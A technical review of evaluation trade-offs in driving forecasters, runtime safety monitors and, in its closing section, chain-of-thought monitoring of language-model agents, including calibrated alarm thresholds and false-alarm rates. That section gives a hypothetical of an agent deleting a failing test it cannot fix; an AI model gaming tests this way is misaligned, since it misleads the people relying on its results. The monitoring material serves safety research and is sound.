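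| System | Path error | Driving score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 37.72 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 52.80 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 39.42 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 65.89 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 39.88 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 42.91 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 23.63 |

UniAD has the lowest path error of the seven systems but the second-worst driving score, while Hydra-NeXt has a middling error and the best score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and score, with a p-value of 0.43, but ranking the seven systems in the table gives −0.14. A negative correlation is in the hoped-for direction because lower error is better. Neither value is close to significant, since seven systems would require a correlation of about 0.79 in either direction.

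They then did the same for the score used by NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates four seconds of the planned path while all other traffic follows its recorded course. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12.

NC is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. An otherwise perfect plan that covers only 80% of the possible distance scores 11/12, or 0.92, and one that makes no progress still scores 7/12, or 0.58.

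Over eight systems, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score (p = 0.002), which is good evidence that published systems with high NAVSIM scores tend to drive better in Bench2Drive. There is weaker evidence that the NAVSIM score is a better guide than path error. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 0.98 for the NAVSIM correlation and about −0.88 to 0.56 for the path error correlation of −0.36, so path error could be a strong guide, a useless one or a misleading one. The two samples also share only three systems, and their driving scores follow different rules. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the rules in the table and 73.86 under the rules used for the NAVSIM sample.

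Eight systems are also too few to choose between formulas. Wang and colleagues got the same correlation of 0.90 from NC × DAC × EP, and even from adding DAC and EP. The progress measure alone had a correlation of 0.83 and the collision measure 0.45. But all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, and with so little variation, the lower correlation doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress.

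SafeDrive, the most interesting exception, has the best scores of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for driving too slowly. Their own data don't fit this explanation well, because SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which moved ahead of it in the closed-loop ranking. The rules used for these eight systems also leave slow driving out of the driving score. Chance may be part of the explanation, because the same system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs and most published scores come from a single run.

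It is still plausible that open-loop tests miss problems that affect closed-loop driving. A slightly slow plan loses about 2% of its NAVSIM score over four seconds, but on a whole route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. A lane change that cuts closely in front of another car may look safe when that car replays its recorded path, though a real driver might brake or swerve. Guan and colleagues note that closed-loop scores also depend on the controller that turns the plan into steering and braking, which open-loop tests may leave out.

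Comparing versions of one system avoids many of the design differences between systems. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo researchers found in 2025 that closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop loss decreased within one family of networks, but that this relation did not hold between families. Guo and colleagues tested 20 saved versions from the training of their own system, iPad. Versions with lower path error tended to drive better in closed loop, as did those with higher composite scores or more progress. Path error may therefore be a fair guide to whether further training has improved a system, even if it's a poor way to choose between systems.

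In the iPad test, versions that scored better on the open-loop collision and time-to-collision measures drove worse in closed loop. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because the traffic in the open-loop test doesn't react to the car. The test compared twenty versions of one network, not independent systems, so the result may apply only to iPad.

### Smaller forecasters and different planners

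The leading competitions in forecasting other road users' movements now separate entries by tiny differences, with only 8 centimetres between the top 20 for Waymo's dataset. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether such small gains in accuracy improve driving.

The experiment used 50 scenes of 15 seconds each from recorded drives, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. In each scene, the car and another road user were on course to reach the same point within three seconds of each other. The experiment paired each forecaster with two planners. The single-path planner uses only the most probable path for each road user. The contingency planner prepares responses to several possible paths but starts them all the same way, so the car can observe more before choosing one.

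Three of the forecasters were neural networks, and each also had a "Mini" version with fewer parameters. Another extrapolated current motion, and an "oracle" replayed what the road users actually did. The planning score ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene where the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

| Forecaster | Parameters (millions) | ADE, best of six | Score, single-path planner | Collisions | Score, contingency planner | Collisions |
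| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | – | 0 | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.53 m | 0.693 | 10% | 0.836 | 4% |
| Autobot | 1.5 | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.20 m | 0.580 | 14% | 0.805 | 4% |
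| Extrapolation | – | 2.23 m or more | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

Shrinking the prediction networks barely reduced driving performance. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, yet it did equally well with one planner and better with the other. Autobot-Mini had twice Autobot's prediction error but about the same driving scores. Across all six comparisons, the largest drop in driving score from shrinking a network was 0.005.

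Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may have overfitted to the forecasting benchmarks, but the results don't establish that smaller networks drive better. With 50 scenes, each collision adds 2 percentage points to the collision rate. MTR-Mini had fewer collisions than MTR with the contingency planner (one against four) but more with the single-path planner (eight against six).

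The choice of planner affected driving performance more than the choice of forecaster. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner caused collisions in 6 of the 50 scenes and scored 0.746. The contingency planner scored 0.748 using only extrapolated forecasts. Its performance held up until the forecast error during the drive exceeded about 1.3 metres.

Accuracy still matters, since the oracle has the highest score with both planners. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that better forecasts cause worse driving. It is better evidence for a mismatch, combined with diminishing returns once a forecaster is good enough for its planner. Forecast errors also grew in the scenes that mattered most. Wayformer's error rose from 0.50 metres on its usual test data to 0.87 metres during the simulated drives.

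Steadiness is useful, but displacement error doesn't measure it. Forecasting competitions require one forecast per scene, while a car makes a new forecast many times a second. Suppose a forecaster gives the cyclist a 51% chance of swerving in one frame and 49% in the next. The forecast has hardly changed, but the most probable path has switched, and a single-path planner may alternate between braking and accelerating. Autobot's forecasts changed about twice as much from step to step as those of MTR and Wayformer, which may explain its poor results with the single-path planner. Extrapolation was the steadiest and, when paired with that planner, tied for the best score among the real forecasters.

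All other traffic followed its recorded course, which made the comparison between forecasters fairer but removed the reactions that Tran and colleagues consider most important. Some of the collisions might not have happened on a real road, where the other driver could have braked.

### Progress, comfort and safety in closed loop

True trade-offs are easier to find between different aspects of driving than between forecast accuracy and driving performance. For example, in Guo and colleagues' test of 20 versions, those that scored better for comfort in open loop had lower driving scores, probably because Bench2Drive contains many hazards that require abrupt braking.

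Driving score and smoothness also conflict when different systems are compared. On Bench2Drive, the five systems with driving scores above 59 all had smooth motion in less than 29% of path segments, while the five with smooth motion in more than 43% all had driving scores below 46. Some systems do poorly on both measures, such as AD-MLP, which was smooth in only 23% of segments. The conflict would probably be smaller on a benchmark with fewer emergencies.

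Progress and infractions can conflict as well. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for motorway roadworks, with real recordings and a simulated counterpart, and tested small versions of UniAD and VAD. On the real recordings, VAD had a lower average collision rate than UniAD by day and by night. Its path error by day was also lower, at 0.62 metres compared with 0.74 for UniAD.

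In closed loop, UniAD completed 80% of the route on average and VAD 76%. VAD committed fewer infractions, with an average penalty factor of 0.85 compared with UniAD's 0.79, where 1 means no infractions. These differences nearly cancelled out, leaving the overall driving scores only 0.02 apart. Open-loop tests can't measure this trade-off between route completion and infractions because the recording fixes how far the car travels.

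Xie and colleagues ran each planner once over 85 routes and don't treat the overall scores as a ranking. The closed-loop versions were also trained only on simulated data, unlike those tested on real recordings, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Results from only two planners can't establish whether the trade-off is unavoidable.

Changing the training can ease some of these conflicts. A model trained only on recordings never has to recover from its own mistakes. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) let a model follow its own planned path for two seconds in simulation, then trained it to return to the human driver's path from wherever it had drifted. Some of the simulated traffic reacted to the model's car. They report that collision rates fell by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% at busy intersections in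 another dataset, with no loss in how well the car kept to its route. They measured this with replayed traffic, which does not react to the car, so the size of the gain when other drivers react is not yet known.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

If the problem is a mismatch, a better measure should count an error according to what it does to the plan. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) and *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) describe one method. Software first learns from recorded human driving a cost function C, which gives a low cost to plans like those people choose. It then calculates how much the cost responds to a small change in the forecast for each road user:

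weighted error = Σ wᵢ × eᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to |∂C/∂p̂ᵢ|,

where eᵢ is the ordinary error for road user i and p̂ᵢ is the forecast position. In the example with two forecasters, suppose the weights are 0.05 for the motorway car and 0.95 for the cyclist. A's weighted error is then 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1.0 = 0.96, and B's is 0.05 × 2.0 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.58. B is now the better forecaster, as it should be.

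One weakness is that a derivative measures only the effect of a small change. If a forecaster wrongly places the cyclist far from the car's path, moving her forecast position a few centimetres does not change the plan. Weights calculated at that forecast would be close to zero, so the measure would miss a dangerous error.

Planning KL divergence (PKL), which researchers designed for object detection, avoids this by comparing whole plans. The planner runs once with the true positions and once with the detector's output, and each run gives a probability for every possible plan. If P is the first set of probabilities and Q the second, the measure is

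PKL = Σ P × log(P/Q).

The same calculation works for forecasts. Suppose that, given the cyclist's true path, the planner assigns a 90% probability to braking and 10% to driving on. With A's forecast, it assigns 20% and 80%, for a PKL of 1.15. With B's forecast, it assigns 95% and 5%, for a PKL of 0.02. CAPO, a related measure for forecasts, gives more weight to road users who provoke stronger reactions from the car.

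In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) report a preliminary study of 9,059 real-world scenarios that found only a weak relation between ADE and driving performance. They argue that accuracy is enough on a quiet motorway, but that at a busy crossing the planner needs forecasts that cover everything other road users might do. Their measure therefore uses a network to estimate how critical a scene is, and in more critical scenes it gives more weight to the spread of the forecast paths and less to their error. The spread is the product of the standard deviations along the longest and shortest axes of the forecast positions, so standard deviations of 3 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it give a spread of 1.5 square metres.

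Da and colleagues report that this combination tracks driving performance better than displacement error does. But the spread term doesn't measure whether the extra paths are plausible. A forecaster could raise it by predicting pedestrian paths in every direction, which might leave a vehicle with a cautious planner unable to move.

A measure based on plans also depends on the planner. In Bouzidi and colleagues' experiment, extrapolation tied for the best score when used with the single-path planner but had the worst when used with the contingency planner, so a measure built around one planner would favor the wrong forecaster for the other. Such a measure can also miss dangerous errors if the planner is flawed. If the planner does not respond to cyclists, errors in forecasting their movements do not affect its plans, and PKL gives those errors no weight. Engineers therefore have to recalculate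 the measure whenever they change the planner, and check separately that the planner responds to the hazards they care about. The same applies to a runtime monitor that raises an alarm only for forecast errors that would change the plan.

Tran and colleagues' more basic objection is that researchers calculate PKL and CAPO on recordings. The measures can show that a wrong forecast would have made the car merge in front of the van, but not whether the van would then have braked.

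## Added safety against lost availability in runtime monitors

A runtime monitor accepts or rejects each of a model's outputs. After a rejection, the system switches to a fallback action. A car brakes or hands over to its driver, an aircraft breaks off its approach, and a drone abandons its delivery. This may prevent an accident if the output was wrong, but if it was right, the system gives up part of its mission with no gain in safety.

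### Scoring the benefit and the price

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed measuring the benefit and the price separately. They give every moment a safety reward, such as −1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and a mission reward, such as 1 while the car is moving and 0 while it stands still. The rewards that follow an output add up to its safety return S and its mission return M. Over a set of test cases,

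safety gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)

residual hazard = average of (S with a perfect model − S with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it).

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, because the term for the monitored system cancels out.

Many studies use simplified returns because nobody can calculate all the consequences of an output. An output's safety return is 0 if it is wrong and the monitor accepts it, and 1 otherwise. Its mission return is 0 if it is right and the monitor rejects it, and 1 otherwise. The three measures then become the shares of all cases that are rejected errors, accepted errors and rejected correct outputs. Dividing the first share, the safety gain, by the model's error rate gives the monitor's recall.

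The shortcut can make a monitor look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, with smoke, sun glare, noise and other faults in the camera images. Their monitor stopped the car when the contrast was too low or when a box suddenly appeared in front of it. They scored the results in two ways:

| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
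| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each image separately | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches three-quarters of the errors on single images and wrongly rejects 6.5% of the images. When driving, it prevents half of the accidents but reduces availability by 80%. The availability loss is much larger than the false rejection rate because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If 6.5% of frames triggered false alarms at random, the first would come after about 15 frames on average, and each run had 220. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so 80% is probably too pessimistic an estimate of lost availability, but 6.5% is clearly too optimistic.

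A false alarm is itself dangerous for some machines. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for a drone that has lost track of its position over a city and has to land. The drone's software picks possible landing zones from a camera image. The monitor rechecks each zone at higher resolution and rejects any that seems to contain a road or a building. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

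This monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored zone by zone, but only about a third when scored by where the drone would actually land (safety gain 0.108, residual hazard 0.212). Rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with a worse one or with only the parachute, and the safety gain is then negative.

### Finding a runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) used the shortcut to test three monitors on a small neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways absent from the training data. A picture counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there.

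The network made errors on 20.2% of the pictures. (The paper also gives its recall as 78.1%, which would mean errors on at least 21.9%, since each picture shows one runway. The two figures don't quite agree.)

The monitors work as follows:

- **Operating conditions.** This monitor doesn't look at the picture. It checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain (ODD), for example that the aircraft is within 3 nautical miles of the runway and banking by no more than 10 degrees.
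- **Unfamiliar inputs.** This monitor measures the picture's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejects the picture if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training data.
- **Model errors.** This monitor reads the network's internal values for each box that the network reports. It rejects the output if the values fall outside the ranges seen in training when the network was right.

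The table restates the results per 1,000 pictures. The network gets 202 of these wrong and 798 right. The last column shows how many errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of pictures at random.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Right outputs rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
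| Unfamiliar inputs | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model errors | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| Conditions and unfamiliar inputs | 74 | 127 | 275 | 70 |
| Conditions and model errors | 74 | 127 | 203 | 56 |
| Unfamiliar inputs and model errors | 71 | 131 | 202 | 55 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

The monitors for operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs together reject 349 pictures and catch 74 errors, only four more than random rejection would. The network is wrong on 19.5% of the pictures they accept, compared with 20.2% of all pictures. With all three monitors, the system rejects 48% of the errors and 39% of the correct outputs, and the network is wrong on 17.7% of the pictures accepted.

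Only the model-error monitor does much better than chance. Pairing it with the operating-conditions check adds as much safety as pairing that check with the unfamiliar-input monitor, and keeps 72 more correct outputs per 1,000.

The operating-conditions monitor is meant to keep the system from running outside the conditions it was designed for, even if the network would perform well there. About a fifth of the test images fall outside the permitted approach. Rejecting a correct output on these images counts as lost availability, although the system shouldn't be operating there at all. An aircraft on a normal approach would trigger this monitor much less often, so the monitor would probably reduce availability less in service.

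Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and better ones may exist. Their figures also don't give the number of landings an aircraft would abort, which depends on whether rejections cluster and how many in a row the system tolerates.

### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then altered the same pictures in five ways, each at three strengths. The check on operating conditions can't detect these changes, because the aircraft's position stays the same. The other two monitors gave these results, again per 1,000 pictures:

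| Pictures | Errors by the network | Unfamiliar inputs: errors rejected | Right outputs rejected | Model errors: errors rejected | Right outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 202 | 41 | 150 | 40 | 66 |
| Mild fog | 242 | 89 | 311 | 50 | 76 |
| Strong fog | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
| Strong brightness | 605 | 605 | 395 | 204 | 98 |
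| Strong noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

On unaltered pictures, the two monitors catch about the same number of errors, but the model-error monitor loses less availability. In most altered conditions, the unfamiliar-input monitor catches far more errors. Under strong noise and strong brightness it leaves no residual hazard, but only because it rejects every picture, which makes the camera unusable.

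That is reasonable under strong noise, when the network is wrong four times out of five. It is harder to justify in strong fog, where the network is still right on 707 pictures and the monitor rejects 666 of them. Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rate because such conditions are rare. The system's stated operating conditions also exclude fog. A pilot can fly a missed approach and try again, but a car that enters a fog bank on a motorway may have no equally safe alternative.

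The unfamiliar-input monitor does not respond to every kind of damage either. With medium frosted-glass blur, it misses more than four-fifths of the errors, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties it measures.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Ferreira and colleagues want engineers to judge monitors by the wrong outputs they catch, because many unfamiliar inputs do no harm and some ordinary ones cause errors. Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection often fails to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from model errors. Dario and colleagues point out that many "OOD detectors" read the network's internal features or outputs, so an alarm could come from an unfamiliar input or from the network's failure to interpret an ordinary one. They therefore classify these methods as model-error monitors.

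Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor for one kind of error, in which the widely used detector YOLOv8 misses a person. It works in four steps:

1. The monitor reads YOLOv8's internal features for the image.
2. DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled images, processes the same image.
3. Two small networks convert each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, a and b.
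4. The monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between the lists, (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖), and rejects the image if it is too low.

The monitor is trained on images in which YOLOv8 has either found everyone or missed someone. It learns to produce similar lists of 64 numbers in the first case and dissimilar ones in the second. Two random lists of that length are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the researchers expect a strange image to cause an alarm by default.

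On 2,693 ordinary photographs, the monitor had an AUROC of 92.9% for distinguishing images with a missed person from those without. Three OOD detectors that used YOLOv8's features scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, barely better than guessing. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity poorly predicts errors on ordinary images. It is weaker evidence for the monitor's design, because the monitor had learned from labelled failures, while the OOD detectors had seen only safe images. Replacing the monitor's comparison of angles with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels gave nearly as good a result.

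YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The improvement comes entirely from rejecting images in which YOLOv8 missed many people. The threshold allows false alarms on 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 finds everyone. A car would lose more frames than that, because the monitor also rejects images in which YOLOv8 missed someone. These rejections count towards the safety gain, but the car still has to act without a usable output.

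The results are much weaker on unfamiliar image styles. Over six collections, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, recall among accepted images averaged 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without the monitor. The paper's conclusion claims about 85% for new visual domains as well, which its own results contradict. In bad weather, the condition most relevant to driving, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The OOD detectors also became more useful on these collections, with AUROCs of up to 68.9%, because images that differ greatly from the training data are more likely to cause errors. Running DINO alongside YOLOv8 also adds a delay, which the researchers did not measure.

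### Ignoring harmless errors

Most errors don't lead to accidents, so a monitor that reacts to all of them reduces the system's availability for little added safety. If it reacts only to dangerous errors, it has to detect very rare events.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, measured this trade-off in monitors that use the weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as contrast. They counted an error as hazardous only if the detector missed a stopped car ahead and would cause a collision. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of these misses but wrongly rejected 77% of all outputs. Their own monitor, which uses human-readable rules, wrongly rejected only 3% of outputs but caught none of the hazardous misses.

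Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim that their monitor improves safety. They argue that little safety was left to gain because they had already excluded conditions in which the detector was unreliable. The test had only about ten hazardous misses, too few to rank the monitors. The sum of safety gain and residual hazard also differs between monitors, which shouldn't happen with the same detector and images. Weather and contrast are probably weak predictors of whether a detector will miss a particular car.

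An alarm for forecast errors can take into account how much they matter to the car, because the planner already calculates a cost that measures how good or bad each situation is. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) compares the planner's expected cost with the cost that actually arose. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane. If the neighbour turns towards the automated car, the cost rises and the alarm should sound. If it turns away, the forecast is just as wrong but the cost falls, so there should be no alarm.

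The forecaster supplies sample forecasts, and the planner calculates a cost for each. At the forecast time, the monitor calculates the actual cost and raises an alarm if it ranks near the top of the sample costs. Because the planner needs the sample costs anyway, the extra calculation takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

The rank can be set without any test data. Let M be the number of samples, and suppose the alarm sounds when at most n of them cost more than the real outcome. If a real cost in the top share p of the forecast distribution counts as an anomaly, then

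chance of a false alarm ≤ Σ C(M, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(M − i), summed from i = 0 to n,

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of M. With 59 samples, p = 5% and n = 0, the limit is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The corresponding limit on missed anomalies is 100% minus this, or 95.2%, so the formula can give a useful guarantee against one kind of error but not both.

Farid and colleagues tested the cost-based alarm on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving, and labelled 3.5% of them by eye as containing a harmful forecast error. It had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for an alarm that sounded whenever a road user did something the forecaster had given a low probability. At its best threshold, the cost-based alarm missed 7.9% of harmful errors and raised false alarms on 8.4% of the other stretches. In 1,000 stretches with 35 harmful errors, it would catch 32 and raise 81 false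 alarms, while the other alarm would catch 26 and raise about 440 false alarms.

The guarantee held less well in practice. An alarm set to miss at most 5% missed 13.9% of the errors that people had labelled harmful. The theory defined anomalies as the top 5% of costs, but about the top 35% best matched human judgement. The alarm also comes late, because the monitor must wait until the other road user departs from the forecast. Two newer monitors avoid this wait. Sharifi and colleagues forecast a safety measure directly, and Chahine and colleagues measure how hard it is for the controller to keep a safe distance.

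### A simple component that can overrule a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one whose behaviour engineers can prove. The capable controller normally runs the system, and the simple one takes over when the system gets close to an unsafe state. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still bring the system to safety. Engineers don't need to show that the capable controller is reliable, but the system has to stay within the states from which the simple controller can recover.

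Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier version for perception, Perception Simplex. In that design, a neural network detects obstacles and drives, while a simple geometric program looks for obstacles in the lidar data. The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program. For illustration, take k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres. The program then guarantees detection of an obstacle 0.9 metres high at up to 40 metres, and of one 0.5 metres high at up to 20 metres. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 40 metres from 91 km/h but within 20 metres only from 64 km/h, ignoring reaction time. Protecting the car from lower obstacles therefore means driving more slowly.

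Availability also suffers because the program can only respond by bringing the car to a full stop. It can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop for something beside the car's path.

Synergistic Simplex adds two links to reduce these stops. Through one, the safety program reports to the planner which limits its plan breaks and requests another plan. The car uses the new plan if the program can verify it and otherwise brakes. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the program checks every plan before the car uses it.

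The safety program also uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away. Safety standards normally forbid this use of unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that it preserves the guarantee if the information is independent of the function that the program is checking. They represent the software as a graph in which an arrow runs from each function to those that depend on it. Lane detection is independent of obstacle detection if no path of arrows leads from either one to the other. The program may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault there could then disable both the detector and its check.

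The guarantee covers cases in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the chance that an unchecked obstacle fault does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety program. The chance of an unsafe plan when both functions fail is then

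| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.8, f₃ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.30 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.58 |
| Neural network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.86 |

Bansal and colleagues assume that lane detection is correct, just as a Simplex design has to assume that the brakes work. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. But a lane fault can now also make the program treat an obstacle straight ahead as if it were in the next lane, whereas Perception Simplex would have stopped the car.

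Tests in a driving simulator measured the benefit over ten runs per design, in which the neural network was made to ignore a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone hit it every time, and both Simplex designs always stopped. When the obstacle was beside the lane, Perception Simplex completed one of its ten runs and Synergistic Simplex completed seven, with no collisions. The network alone completed all ten, in about 10.5 seconds compared with 15 for the Simplex designs. In a separate simulator, the link that requests a new plan let the car finish 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane.

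These results show that extra information can recover much of the lost availability. However, the safety guarantee was tested only under favourable conditions, with lane estimates assumed to be correct, working sensors and no other traffic.

### Monitors that fail together with the model

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and its monitor also fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose both work perfectly by day but each fails 10% of the time at night, when a tenth of the driving takes place. Each still fails 1% of the time overall, but both now fail together once in 1,000 cases, even if their failures at night are independent. If they always fail on the same pedestrians, the monitor adds no safety.

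Monitors that read the model's internal features are especially prone to this problem. In the runway experiment, the model-error monitor rejected 20% of the errors on unaltered pictures but only 6% under strong noise. It also rejected 46% of the correct outputs under strong noise, so an alarm meant that the network was probably right. One likely reason is that this monitor examines only the boxes that the network reports, so it cannot catch the error when noise hides the runway and the network reports nothing.

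Guerin and colleagues compared a monitor based on an image classifier's own features with one based on a separate network, trained on the same images to compress and reconstruct them. On pictures with altered brightness, the first monitor caught 23% of the classifier's errors, no more than randomly rejecting the same number of pictures would have caught. The monitor with a separate network caught 57%, only slightly more than the 49% expected from random rejection, and it wrongly rejected twice as many correct outputs as the first monitor.

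Two separate networks given the same image can both miss a pedestrian in deep shadow. A different sensor would give more protection, but in the simulated car that Bansal and colleagues used, the neural network and the safety program both relied on lidar, and one network detected both lanes and obstacles. Their definition of independence allows this because it only rules out one function depending on the other. A dirty lidar or a patch of fog could therefore affect the obstacle detector, the lane estimate and the safety program at the same time, and the proof doesn't establish how often that would happen.

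## Task performance against readable reasoning in language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back to it. At each step, an agent repairing a program that fails one of its tests writes some reasoning, takes an action, such as editing a file or running the tests, and reads the result. A long task can take hundreds of steps.

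A language-model agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, gives a monitor (usually another language model) information that a pedestrian detector doesn't provide. For example, if an agent deletes a failing test, the deletion alone could look like legitimate clean-up. But if the agent first writes that it can't fix the program and will remove the test instead, the monitor can raise an alarm before the deletion. A model that needs less written reasoning is faster and cheaper to run, but it gives the monitor less to read.

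False alarms reduce availability here too. In a system that OpenAI described in July 2026, the monitor can pause an agent's session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for its internal work in August. The flagged process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

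### False alarms over a whole run

If a monitor raises a false alarm with probability a at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a monitor has a 1% false alarm rate per step and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one over 100 steps is 63%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a per-step rate of about 0.05% for 100 steps, or about 0.005% for 1,000 steps.

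As in pedestrian detection, false alarms can cluster. If they occur only in a few unusual tasks, but at every step of those tasks, false alarms at the same 1% rate interrupt only 1% of runs. The rate per step therefore doesn't reliably predict how often the agent will stop.

Long runs can also help the monitor, because it has several chances to detect misconduct that continues over several steps but only one chance to detect a single harmful deletion.

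Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid the problem of dependent steps by calibrating the alarm on whole sequences. After each step t, a separate model called a verifier gives a score sₜ, such as the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. Its two risks are

false alarm risk = P(sₜ < λ at some step, given that the sequence is safe)

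missed detection risk = P(sₜ ≥ λ at every step, given that the sequence is unsafe).

Only the lowest score in a sequence affects whether the alarm sounds, so engineers can set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect n safe sequences and note the lowest score in each.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the sequences whose lowest score falls below it. Call this number k.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the false alarm risk they will accept.

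With 199 safe sequences and a limit of 5%, k, the number of false alarms allowed among those sequences, can be at most 9. This keeps the false alarm risk within 5% on average over possible calibration sets, but the threshold from any one set can still exceed the limit. A stricter version keeps the risk within the limit for a chosen share of those sets. For a share of 90%, the bound that Schirmer and colleagues use would allow only 4 false alarms, so the monitor would miss more unsafe sequences.

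The same method can limit missed detections by using unsafe sequences and choosing the lowest threshold that meets the limit. It needs at least 19 unsafe examples to guarantee a risk of missed detection of at most 5%, and that many may be hard to find when misconduct is rare. As with any single threshold, a lower limit on missed detections brought more false alarms.

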